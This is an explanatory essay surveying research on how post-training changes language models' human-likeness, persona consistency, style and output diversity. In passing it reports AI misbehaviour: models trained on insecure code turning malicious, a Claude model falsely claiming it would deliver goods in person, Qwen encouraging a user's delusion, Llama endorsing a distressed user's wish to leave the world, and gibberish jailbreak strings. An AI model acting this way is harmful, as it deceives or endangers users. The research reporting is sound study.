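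The most useful evidence on the effect of further training is Centaur's performance on tasks it has never seen. In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested it on new tasks from Psych-201, and it fitted people better than before its fine-tuning, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. In the earlier preprint, they also tested three other models that developers had fine-tuned from Llama: one for following instructions, one for a mixture of uses including role-play, and one for reasoning. None of them predicted people better than the base model did. Of these models, only the one trained on human choices improved on its base model, so the target of further training matters more than further training itself.

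## Why a post-trained model can seem more human

Base models usually predict people's choices better than post-trained models do, but they are poor conversation partners. When asked a question, a base model may ramble, change the subject, or write the user's next message and then answer it. A post-trained model stops at the end of its turn and keeps a consistent manner throughout the conversation, as a person would.

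Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the difference in a formula. They describe human conversation, which a base model learns to approximate, as a mixture of speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next thing someone says, and z is whatever the text leaves unstated about the speaker, such as personality, mood and goals. The formula describes choosing a speaker who fits the conversation, then writing what that speaker would say. Many speakers fit a short opening, so two samples from a base model can seem to be by different writers. Kang and colleagues argue that after post-training, the personality in z hardly depends on c, so the same character replies whatever came before.

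The formula also suggests why a base model can change speaker partway through a text. Only the text determines who is speaking, so the model in effect selects a speaker again at every step and can switch to a new one after an ambiguous passage. Kang and colleagues report that base models sometimes drift off topic and lose track of a speaker's intentions in long exchanges.

### One character selected from many

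In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a general account of AI assistants on a similar idea. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, because predicting the next line of a story or a forum argument requires some model of what the people in it want and believe. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, the language model resembles an author, and users talk to a character in the author's story. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, do not claim the idea is new, as others had put it forward since 2022.

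The account predicts that a model treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Suppose a model initially treats the Assistant as 99% likely to be well-meaning and 1% likely to be malicious. A malicious programmer slips a security flaw into someone's code half the time, and a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. After one example with such a flaw, the probability of malice rises to about 34%, and after two it is about 96%. Real training is less tidy, but the probability should move in the same direction.

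Experiments have found this kind of spread. Models trained to write insecure code, with no other bad behaviour in the examples, sometimes expressed a desire to harm people. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The most telling result is that models did not become broadly malicious when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but writing it on request suggests an obliging programmer.

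Marks and colleagues also point to the way assistants describe themselves. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards emotional language, so they think this language comes from the human characters in the pretraining text.

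These anecdotes are weaker evidence than the experiments. People who write about biology routinely say "our ancestors", and a model could pick up the phrase without simulating a person. Raters may also reward warm or excited phrasing even if no developer intended them to. The claim to be wearing a blazer is harder to explain in either way, because it is false and of no use to the customer.

Other evidence comes from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts, and patterns found in a base model mostly keep their meaning after post-training. In versions of GPT-4o that narrow training had made malicious, the pattern that most strongly controlled the malice also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple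 classifiers can detect emotion as accurately from a base model's activations as from an instruction-tuned model's. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns for character traits form early in pretraining and can still be used to strengthen or weaken those traits in the finished assistant.

Together these results are good evidence that post-training mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may interpret these reused patterns more easily than patterns the model learns from scratch. If so, researchers would keep finding reuse partly because their tools miss the new patterns.

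### Mistakes no person would make

Some behaviour does not fit this account well. Models with advanced mathematical ability have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. Researchers can also find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, although reading them would not make any human character more compliant.

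Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to poor execution. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who believes it too, even if the chemist is meant to be competent. This explanation is plausible for each case, but it makes the account hard to refute, because it treats human-like behaviour as support and inhuman behaviour as a fault in the simulation.

A critic of the post made a similar complaint about the experiments on insecure code. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the trained models had stayed friendly, supporters could have said that the models had learned to play careless programmers and counted that as a success too. The account's defenders reply that the training examples insert flaws for no apparent reason, which careless people seldom do, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before this training.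 The trained models rarely act maliciously, but they do so more often than before. The critic conceded that the bird names result was harder to dismiss. Supporters would test the account better by publishing predictions before an experiment than by explaining the results afterwards.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the language model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to its characters. At the other, the model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism that brings out whichever character earns the most reward.

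Two of their observations point to different conclusions about how much post-training changes a model. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a programming file, much as a base model might. That suggests the original predictor remains beneath the Assistant. They also wrote a user's message that said a coin flip would decide the next task, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each side about even odds. The model was continuing the user's message, so post-training must have changed more than how it writes the Assistant's lines. The Assistant's preferences may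 affect how the model writes other characters, or the model may have acquired preferences that belong to no character.

### Would the account survive more reinforcement learning?

The persona account is most convincing if post-training teaches little that is new, but reinforcement learning can teach a great deal. Programs that started from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games to imitate, so their play did not come from a character in a text. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger amounts of post-training could produce this kind of goal-directed behaviour in language models. They report an impression that the account did not become less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training.

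Some critics expect a slower change. Long training on difficult tasks might preserve the Assistant character but alter its traits. For example, a model might start out committed to honesty but, after being rewarded for many exceptions, learn to treat convenient omissions as honest. The character could eventually resemble nobody in the pretraining text. Such a model could be perfectly consistent without being very human. Marks and colleagues leave open how far this will go, and most of their evidence so far comes from individual models at single points in time.

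### A direction towards the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the Assistant among a model's other characters. They instructed three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester, ghost and hive mind. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions. The researchers kept the answers in which the model had taken on the role and averaged the activations to give each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

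They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from bards, ghosts and hermits to reviewers, consultants and analysts, and the models ordered the roles very similarly, with correlations above 0.92. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the professional end. To measure this more directly, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for all the fully played roles from the Assistant's average, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

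To see what the axis controls, researchers added a multiple of this direction to a model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. When they told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally wrote that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering further away often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a user had assigned them a villainous role.

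The axis exists in some form before post-training. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama along it as the models completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to derive from helpful human professionals, with the knowledge of being an AI added later. The test does not show that a base model contains a finished Assistant, because the researchers extracted the axis from post-trained models.

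Post-training holds a model near the Assistant end only loosely. The researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test stayed close to the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position. In one conversation, Qwen eventually encouraged a user's delusion about having discovered a new kind of mind. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

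Lu and colleagues prevented much of this by raising the activations along the axis back to a typical value whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Their simulated users may behave differently from real ones. None of the three models was a leading one or used extended reasoning, so today's assistants may keep to their character more consistently.

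A model can seem human by behaving sensibly or by claiming a human past, and the axis separates the two. Near the Assistant end, a model is steady and sensible, like a good professional, and readily states that it is an AI. Further away, it may claim a birthplace and a childhood, but it is also more likely to behave strangely.

### Passing for a person

Turing tests measure how human a model seems to people. In the standard version, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games, each lasting up to five minutes, with students and paid online participants. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A machine that judges could not tell apart from a person would score 50%.

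| System | With a persona prompt | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | not applicable | 23% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt seemed human more often than the real people did. The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, rarely writes more than five words, leaves out full stops and does not pretend to know much. Without the persona, the models did much worse, even though they still had instructions to convince the judge that they were human.

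The prompt thus worked by suppressing many of the assistant habits that post-training instills. Judges most often relied on style, and were especially accurate when they took a gap in knowledge as a sign of a person, so a helpful, articulate and well-informed assistant is easy to spot. Yet post-training probably also made the disguise possible, since it teaches a model to follow a page of instructions about how to behave. Jones and Bergen tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether a base model would do as well if given a few pages of a real teenager's messages to continue.

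How often a model passes as human also depends on who is judging. Llama with the persona prompt won 65% of its games against the online participants but only 45% against students, who shared a campus and its slang with the human witnesses. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *Who are you?* by testing whether a machine can pass for one particular person among people who know them. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages. The researcher's friends and colleagues then chatted with two hidden participants and guessed which was the real researcher.

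When the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the researcher, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing, and with so few rounds the study could reliably detect only large differences. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a much larger project in which researchers built digital copies of people from more than 500 survey answers each. The copies' responses correlated at only 0.20 with those of the people they represented. Passing as a particular person is apparently much harder for a model than passing as human.

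### Grammar, vocabulary and tone

A systematic comparison of texts can find a lot that judges miss in a five-minute chat. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, fiction, news and speech transcripts. They asked six models to continue each text in the same style, then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

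The Llama 3 base models used these features about as often as people did, but the instruction-tuned models did not. The tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", two to five times as often as people. They also preferred abstract nouns such as "reduction" and "consumption", which suit a report better than a chat. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Larger models wrote no more like people than smaller ones did.

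The base models had different faults. One text by the smaller Llama base model repeated the name Deborah 308 times. A simple classifier could still tell the base models' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the shift in style to instruction tuning as a whole. They could not separate the effects of raters' preferences from those of the example tasks, because the developers had not published the details.

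Other comparisons have found a difference in the same direction. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) found that the Llama 3.1 base model came closest to human style overall in English. It also found that results depended on sampling temperature. GPT-3.5 Turbo, when used to continue text, did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0, where it always takes the most probable token. A study that samples at too low a temperature can therefore make any model look less human.

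In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to real social media posts and trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. Base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect, but the classifier still caught them at least 85% of the time at first. Giving a model a description of the user's persona did not make its replies more realistic, but giving it examples of the user's own writing helped a little. The persona prompt that fooled human judges consisted mostly of style rules, which may explain why it worked and these descriptions did not. Some of the base models that best evaded the classifier were also among the furthest from people in the topics and emotions they wrote about.

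Kang and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to human replies and to their own. They tested seven pairs of base and tuned models on five collections of dialogue. Human replies were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own replies. The tuned models' own replies were highly predictable to them, but human replies were much less so, a pattern that Li and colleagues had also found.

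Post-training seems to make a model's tone more human-like. When Cheng and colleagues applied their measure of human-like tone, model answers scored below human answers to the same prompts but above ordinary web text. They attribute the increase over web text to post-training, since models learn from web text in pretraining. The comparison is suggestive at best, because web text includes product listings and encyclopedia articles, whereas assistants hold conversations. A base model continuing a conversation might score just as high. A reply can open with "I'm happy to help" and continue in the grammar of a government report, so the finding is compatible with Reinhart's.

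The preference data showed that readers generally prefer a less human-like tone. Cheng and colleagues also found that texts with a more human-like tone tended to sound warmer, more intimate, more feminine and lower in status. The researchers fear that this combination encourages dependence and stereotypes. When they used DPO to train a model to sound less human-like, it performed as well as before, and annotators preferred its answers.

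### One plausible person and a whole population

A model with one consistent style can resemble people in general more closely than they resemble one another. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites earlier research in which human writers differed more from each other than from any of the language models tested. This would be unsurprising if the models wrote like an average writer. If each writer's style is described by a list of measurements, the average squared distance between two random writers is exactly twice the average squared distance between a writer and the mean. A model that always wrote like the mean would therefore be closer to most people than other people typically are, but its texts would have none of the variety found across different people's writing.

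This is why the same model can hold a convincing conversation and still simulate a population poorly. A judge in a Turing test talks to one character for five minutes and can't tell that everyone else is talking to the same one. The sameness is immediately obvious to a researcher who simulates a thousand voters, who may also find that the simulated groups differ from each other more than real groups do.

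Language models resemble a population of people mostly because of pretraining, which gives them a range of speakers, grammar that varies with the occasion and internal representations of emotion. On nearly every measure in these studies, post-training moves the model further from human text. Both stages, however, help the model resemble one person. The Assistant seems to be based on a helpful professional, a character the model learns in pretraining, and post-training makes the model answer as that character.

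Little of this second step can be credited to human feedback in particular. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers added material about a desired character to the pretraining text from the beginning. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the character's values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, so imitating examples can bring out a character without comparisons between answers. Preference training may do more to suppress other characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that persona traits were suppressed mainly at the DPO stage, though that does not show that human raters' preferences caused the suppression.

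Preference-based training could make models more human-like if developers rewarded human-likeness, which they don't do for ordinary assistants. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6 27B trained specifically for human-like chat. After fine-tuning on examples, 19% of its conversations met every criterion on a checklist that included naturalness, brevity and rhythm. After reinforcement learning, 39% did, compared with 32% for the best model without this training.

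## Whether the lost range can be recovered

Post-training makes many answers rare, but the model may still be able to produce them. A model that gives every user the same joke about coffee may write a different one when asked for something less obvious, or it may have lost the ability to write others. Researchers test this by prompting the model for alternatives.

### Training a model towards one side

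In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side on questions with no right answer, then told them to take the other. The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas about six cultural values, such as individual choice versus duty to a group. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of the value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the answer reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty.

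For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, making 12 copies. They held back every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other topics. On these held-out questions they measured three things:

- The default is how often the model picks the trained pole when the prompt specifies no perspective.
- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to answer from each pole in turn. It has to succeed in both directions.
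- Recognition is the share of questions on which the model can tell which answer fits a description of each pole, again in both directions.

These are the averages for Llama 3.1, including a later repair that trained the models only on recognition questions:

| Measure | Before training | After SFT towards one pole | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pole chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
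| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability fell to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The results for work and family, which the models had not trained on, were almost the same as for the topics they had trained on, so the models had learned a general leaning and not just a list of answers.

Preference training had similar effects, depending on the KL penalty (β). With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's steerability fell below 25% at β = 0.05 but stayed above 80% at β = 2. Its default moved almost entirely to the trained pole in both cases, so a model can have a very narrow default and still take the other side on request.

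With RLHF, Llama 3.1 chose the trained pole by default 52% of the time at a penalty of β = 0.2 and 92% of the time at β = 0.001. (Dierking and colleagues report the inverse of these values, so their β of 1,000 is 0.001 here.) At the weakest penalty, a reward model trained on simulated raters who split 75/25 moved the default as far as one trained on unanimous raters. A 55/45 split moved it to 70%.

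Multiple-choice questions make the loss of steerability look more complete than it is. The researchers also asked Llama to reply in its own words and had a judge model rate each reply from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 meant balance. When told to argue for the side that training had pushed against, the models averaged 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after it. At one point in training, they chose the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question regardless of the instruction, but their written answers still leaned towards the side they had been told to take.

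The written answers of the RLHF models are harder to interpret. The models ended less steerable in writing with a stronger penalty (4.31 at β = 0.1) than with a weaker one (5.38 at β = 0.001), even though a stronger penalty protected steerability in multiple-choice answers. This may be because the penalty in this experiment covered only the relative probability of the two listed answers, so it did nothing to keep the rest of the model's output near its starting point. At β = 0.1, the models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and the judge rejected about 31% of their written answers as malformed. Ordinary RLHF applies the penalty to whole answers, which should prevent much of this damage.

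### Failing to recognise the other side

A model that fails to take the other side when instructed may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify that answer but not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures occurred on questions where the model had also failed to identify the matching answer. The model identified the matching answer but still gave the other one in only a small share of failures.

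They then took the Llama models that had lost nearly all their steerability and trained them only to match answers to descriptions of a pole. This training included no instructions to adopt a view. After a small number of steps, steerability was back above its original level, and most models kept their trained default. However, one of the 12 models chose its trained pole only 35% of the time afterwards, and another produced usable written answers only 21% of the time.

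The low recognition scores don't necessarily mean that training erased what the models had learned about the other pole. Flipping a coin for each answer would give a recognition score of 25%, but the trained models scored 11%. They apparently gave the trained answer even when asked which answer fitted the opposite description. A strong tendency to choose that answer in any similar prompt would produce this score. The models' written answers support this explanation because they leaned towards the other pole, which could hardly have happened if training had erased that information.

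Dierking and colleagues don't claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability, since the prompts for the two tasks have similar wording and training on one might improve the other for that reason alone. A second experiment used 719 political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans. After SFT towards one group's answers, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

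Dierking and colleagues also caution that their experiments don't describe deployed models, whose post-training combines many objectives and values. Each model in the experiments was trained on a few hundred two-option questions about a single value, and the same side was always right. The results show that post-training can destroy steerability, but they don't measure how much an ordinary assistant has lost. For released models, they cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

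### Asking for several answers at once

Users can change the prompt even though they can't retrain the model. In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user writes "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." In their example, the first prompt, sent five times, produced the same pun about coffee getting mugged each time, while the second produced five different jokes.

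Their explanation is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever it receives. Asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke, but asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical set, which contains a range of jokes. The probabilities are numbers the model writes as part of its answer, not the ones it uses to choose tokens. Post-trained models are somewhat able to describe a distribution this way, as their estimates of public opinion showed.

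Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. They measured how much 30 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The table gives averages across models.

| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities | Five with probabilities, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
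| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

Asking for five answers with their probabilities made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer. Asking for a list without probabilities produced about 60% of this gain for stories, 66% for poems and almost 90% for jokes. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes. For stories, they found lists hardly more varied than single answers unless the prompt also asked for probabilities.

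A user can ask for even more unusual answers by setting a probability limit, such as "with probabilities below 0.01". In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits produced more diverse answers.

Verbalized Sampling can also make simulated people more realistic. Zhang and colleagues had models play a person being asked to donate to charity, and compared the amounts they gave with those from real conversations. With Verbalized Sampling, GPT-4.1's donations were about as realistic as those of a small Llama model fine-tuned on the real conversations, though GPT-4.1's language remained more complex than people's.

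Loss of quality limits how much diversity this method can recover. The basic version lowered the judged quality of the writing, especially in smaller models, and asking for too many answers at once lowered it further. Asking the model to reason first avoided most of this loss and improved quality in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The method still recovered only 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

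Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found a similar shortfall with other prompts. They had Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other features, and the researchers used the entropy of the labels to measure variety. The post-trained models wrote more varied stories when asked to brainstorm ideas first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, but their stories were still less varied than the base models'.

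The gap was also wider in larger models, because base models became more varied with size while post-trained models generally became less so. This is compatible with larger models gaining more from Verbalized Sampling, since they may have more hidden variety to recover. But the gap probably overstates what users are missing, because many of the base models' stories were off topic or poor.

### Raising the temperature

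Developers often try to get more varied answers by raising the sampling temperature, T. This setting raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A model that splits 95/5 between "yes" and "no" at T = 1 splits about 81/19 at T = 2, so a higher temperature restores some of the spread for one-word answers. But it flattens the probabilities for every question, including those where high confidence is justified.

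Raising the temperature harms long answers more because it affects every token. Suppose that at each step one suitable token has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.1%. At T = 1, a model writing 200-token answers will make about one bad choice in every five answers. At T = 1.4, the unsuitable tokens' share rises to about 5%, so the model will make about ten bad choices in every answer.

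Slocum and colleagues, for example, asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At the normal temperature, both of their sample stories were about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At T = 1.4, the doctors' names and relatives varied, but one of the two stories broke down into stray words and bits of code.

Springer and colleagues found that raising the temperature of ordinary fine-tuned models lowered the quality of their stories and, beyond a certain point, no longer made them more diverse. If nearly all the stories a model is likely to write share a plot, random changes to individual words will seldom change that plot. But Zhang and colleagues found that combining a moderate increase in temperature with a better prompt improved the balance between diversity and quality.

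### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also try to prevent the loss by changing the training objective, which under common settings concentrates a model's answers even if training works perfectly. Slocum and colleagues do this with soft preference learning, which separates the KL penalty's push towards variety from its push towards the reference model. It maximises

average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

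H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, measures how improbable those answers are under the reference model. If α equals β, the two terms combine into the ordinary KL penalty. Raising α alone rewards variety more without pulling the model harder towards the reference.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A, the reference model was neutral and β was 0.1, so ordinary training produced A 98% of the time. Soft preference learning would produce A about 88% of the time with α = 0.2, and 60% of the time with α = 1, matching the raters.

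A large α can lower the quality of answers, because the optimum raises the reference model's probabilities to the power β/α. Suppose the reference model considers one answer a million times less likely than another. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, that ratio shrinks to about four, so only a low reward can keep the unlikely answer rare. Many unlikely answers are nonsense, and a reward model may not have learned to score them all badly. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell at high values of α, and they recommend a value between ordinary training and full proportionality.

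In tests on small Mistral models, soft preference learning produced more diversity for a given quality than raising the temperature of ordinary DPO, on all nine combinations of measures. It also beat more careful ways of sampling at high temperatures on six of the nine. Most of its output stayed intelligible even with a very large α.

In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where a model should usually just give its best answer. But on the hardest problems in a school mathematics set, soft preference learning outperformed DPO by 10% when both had 128 attempts at each problem, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84 attempts.

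GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards but keep the same objective. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), raises the rewards of good but improbable answers until all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum. It leaves the rewards of bad answers unchanged. If one correct proof is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model and β is 0.1, MARA adds 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, to the rarer proof's reward.

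GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on models that design molecules. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality. But the method requires deciding which answers are good enough for a bonus. An even spread is also a questionable goal for opinions, since it would give a view held by 5% of people the same weight as one held by 60%.

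Sinha and colleagues propose a related change to prevent collapse during training. They divide each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. A correct answer that appears 10% of the time then gets three times the reward of one that appears 30% of the time, which cancels the more common answer's advantage. Developers then no longer need a KL penalty to prevent collapse and can use it only to keep the model near its starting point.

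None of these methods lets a developer choose how often each view should appear. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching to do this. It adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective that penalises divergence between the mix of views in a model's answers and a target mix. They prove that, at the optimum, this changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the model still favours those that RLHF would have favoured. If A and B are opposing views in the 60/40 example, a 50/50 target with a weight of 1 on the new penalty would reduce A's share from 98% to about 59%.

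The practical version is less strict than the theory. A judge model rates the stance of each answer from 1 to 7, and training pools the ratings from many questions before comparing them with the target. A model could therefore meet the target by giving one-sided answers to every question, as long as the answers favoured different sides on different questions.

The researchers tried the method twice on Llama 3 8B, each time rewarding one pole of one value and setting a target mix for another. The rewarded pole rose from 43% to 97% in the first trial and from 82% to 91% in the second. For the value with a target mix, divergence from the target fell by more than half in the first trial and by 40% in the second.

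In the second trial, most of the improvement came from a fall in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%, because the target did not include them. A developer who wants each answer to set out both sides would need a different target. Dierking and colleagues call these trials preliminary and do not settle whether the method preserves steerability.

### Keeping the variety of pretraining

Those methods modify reward-based or preference training, but in the Olmo 3 models most of the variety disappeared earlier, during SFT. Springer and colleagues try to prevent that loss by separating the choice of what to write about from the writing itself. Their method, annotation-anchored training, has three steps:

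1. During pretraining, the model sees short labels before each passage, such as its topic, location and the people in it. It learns to predict the labels as well as the text, and so learns how widely they vary.
2. During SFT, each example answer also has labels, but the model trains almost entirely on the answer. Its habits in choosing labels therefore stay close to those from pretraining.
3. When a user makes a request, the model first writes labels and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

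When asked for a story, one of these models first wrote labels for Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein, then wrote a story that included him. An ordinary fine-tuned model began its story with a young girl named Alice in a tiny cottage.

The researchers tested the method on models they pretrained with 0.6 billion, 1 billion and 2.5 billion parameters. For the largest, the story diversity score was 8.56 for an ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with annotation-anchored training. The method closed about 85% of the gap. The annotation-anchored model averaged 62.3% on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Its stories were also more diverse at a given level of judged quality.

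The method's main drawback is that developers must build it in from the start. They need another language model to label the pretraining text, and the labels replace some of that text. When the researchers added labels only at the SFT stage, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, somewhat closer to ordinary SFT (6.64) than to the full method (7.67). The largest model they trained this way is tiny by current standards. They also did not apply preference training afterwards, and that training might narrow the choice of labels again.

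### Which range is hidden and which is lost

Zhang and colleagues argue that post-trained models retain much of the diversity they learned in pretraining, and that prompting can bring it out. Springer and colleagues argue that models pick up the narrowness of their fine-tuning examples, and that prompting doesn't fully undo this. Their measurements are closer than their conclusions, since both found that prompting recovers a good deal of variety but not all of it.

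Most of the missing range in the subjects of jokes, poems and stories seems to be hidden rather than lost. Rewording a prompt can double the diversity of a model's jokes, which would be impossible if the model had lost the other jokes. When Springer and colleagues made their 2.5-billion-parameter model skip its labels, its diversity score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, almost as low as after ordinary SFT. The same weights thus produced narrow or varied stories depending on whether the model planned first. SFT may therefore narrow a model's choice of subjects more than its ability to write about them.

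Whether prompting can recover lost viewpoints depends on how the model was trained. A model trained with a strong enough KL penalty can still argue for a view that it never offers by default. After heavy one-sided training, instructions to take another view no longer change the model's answers to multiple-choice questions and have less effect on its writing. A short course of recognition training restored steerability even on topics that it left out, so the weights still contain much of what the model needs to express other views. But a user who can only write prompts has no access to it.

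Range is most plausibly really lost in a model's ability to reproduce how people vary. In the bargaining and negotiation games, post-trained models still did worse than base models when told to predict a human participant. The post-trained Llama 2 models also remained worse than their base models at predicting human-written text, even after further training on it. Asking for a list of answers doesn't restore this ability, because a good list of five opinions need not reflect how common each one is among people.

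Further training can restore some of this spread, as it did when Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned post-trained models on human survey answers. But those answers gave the models new information about how people respond, so the models may have learned the spread anew rather than recovered what they had learned in pretraining.
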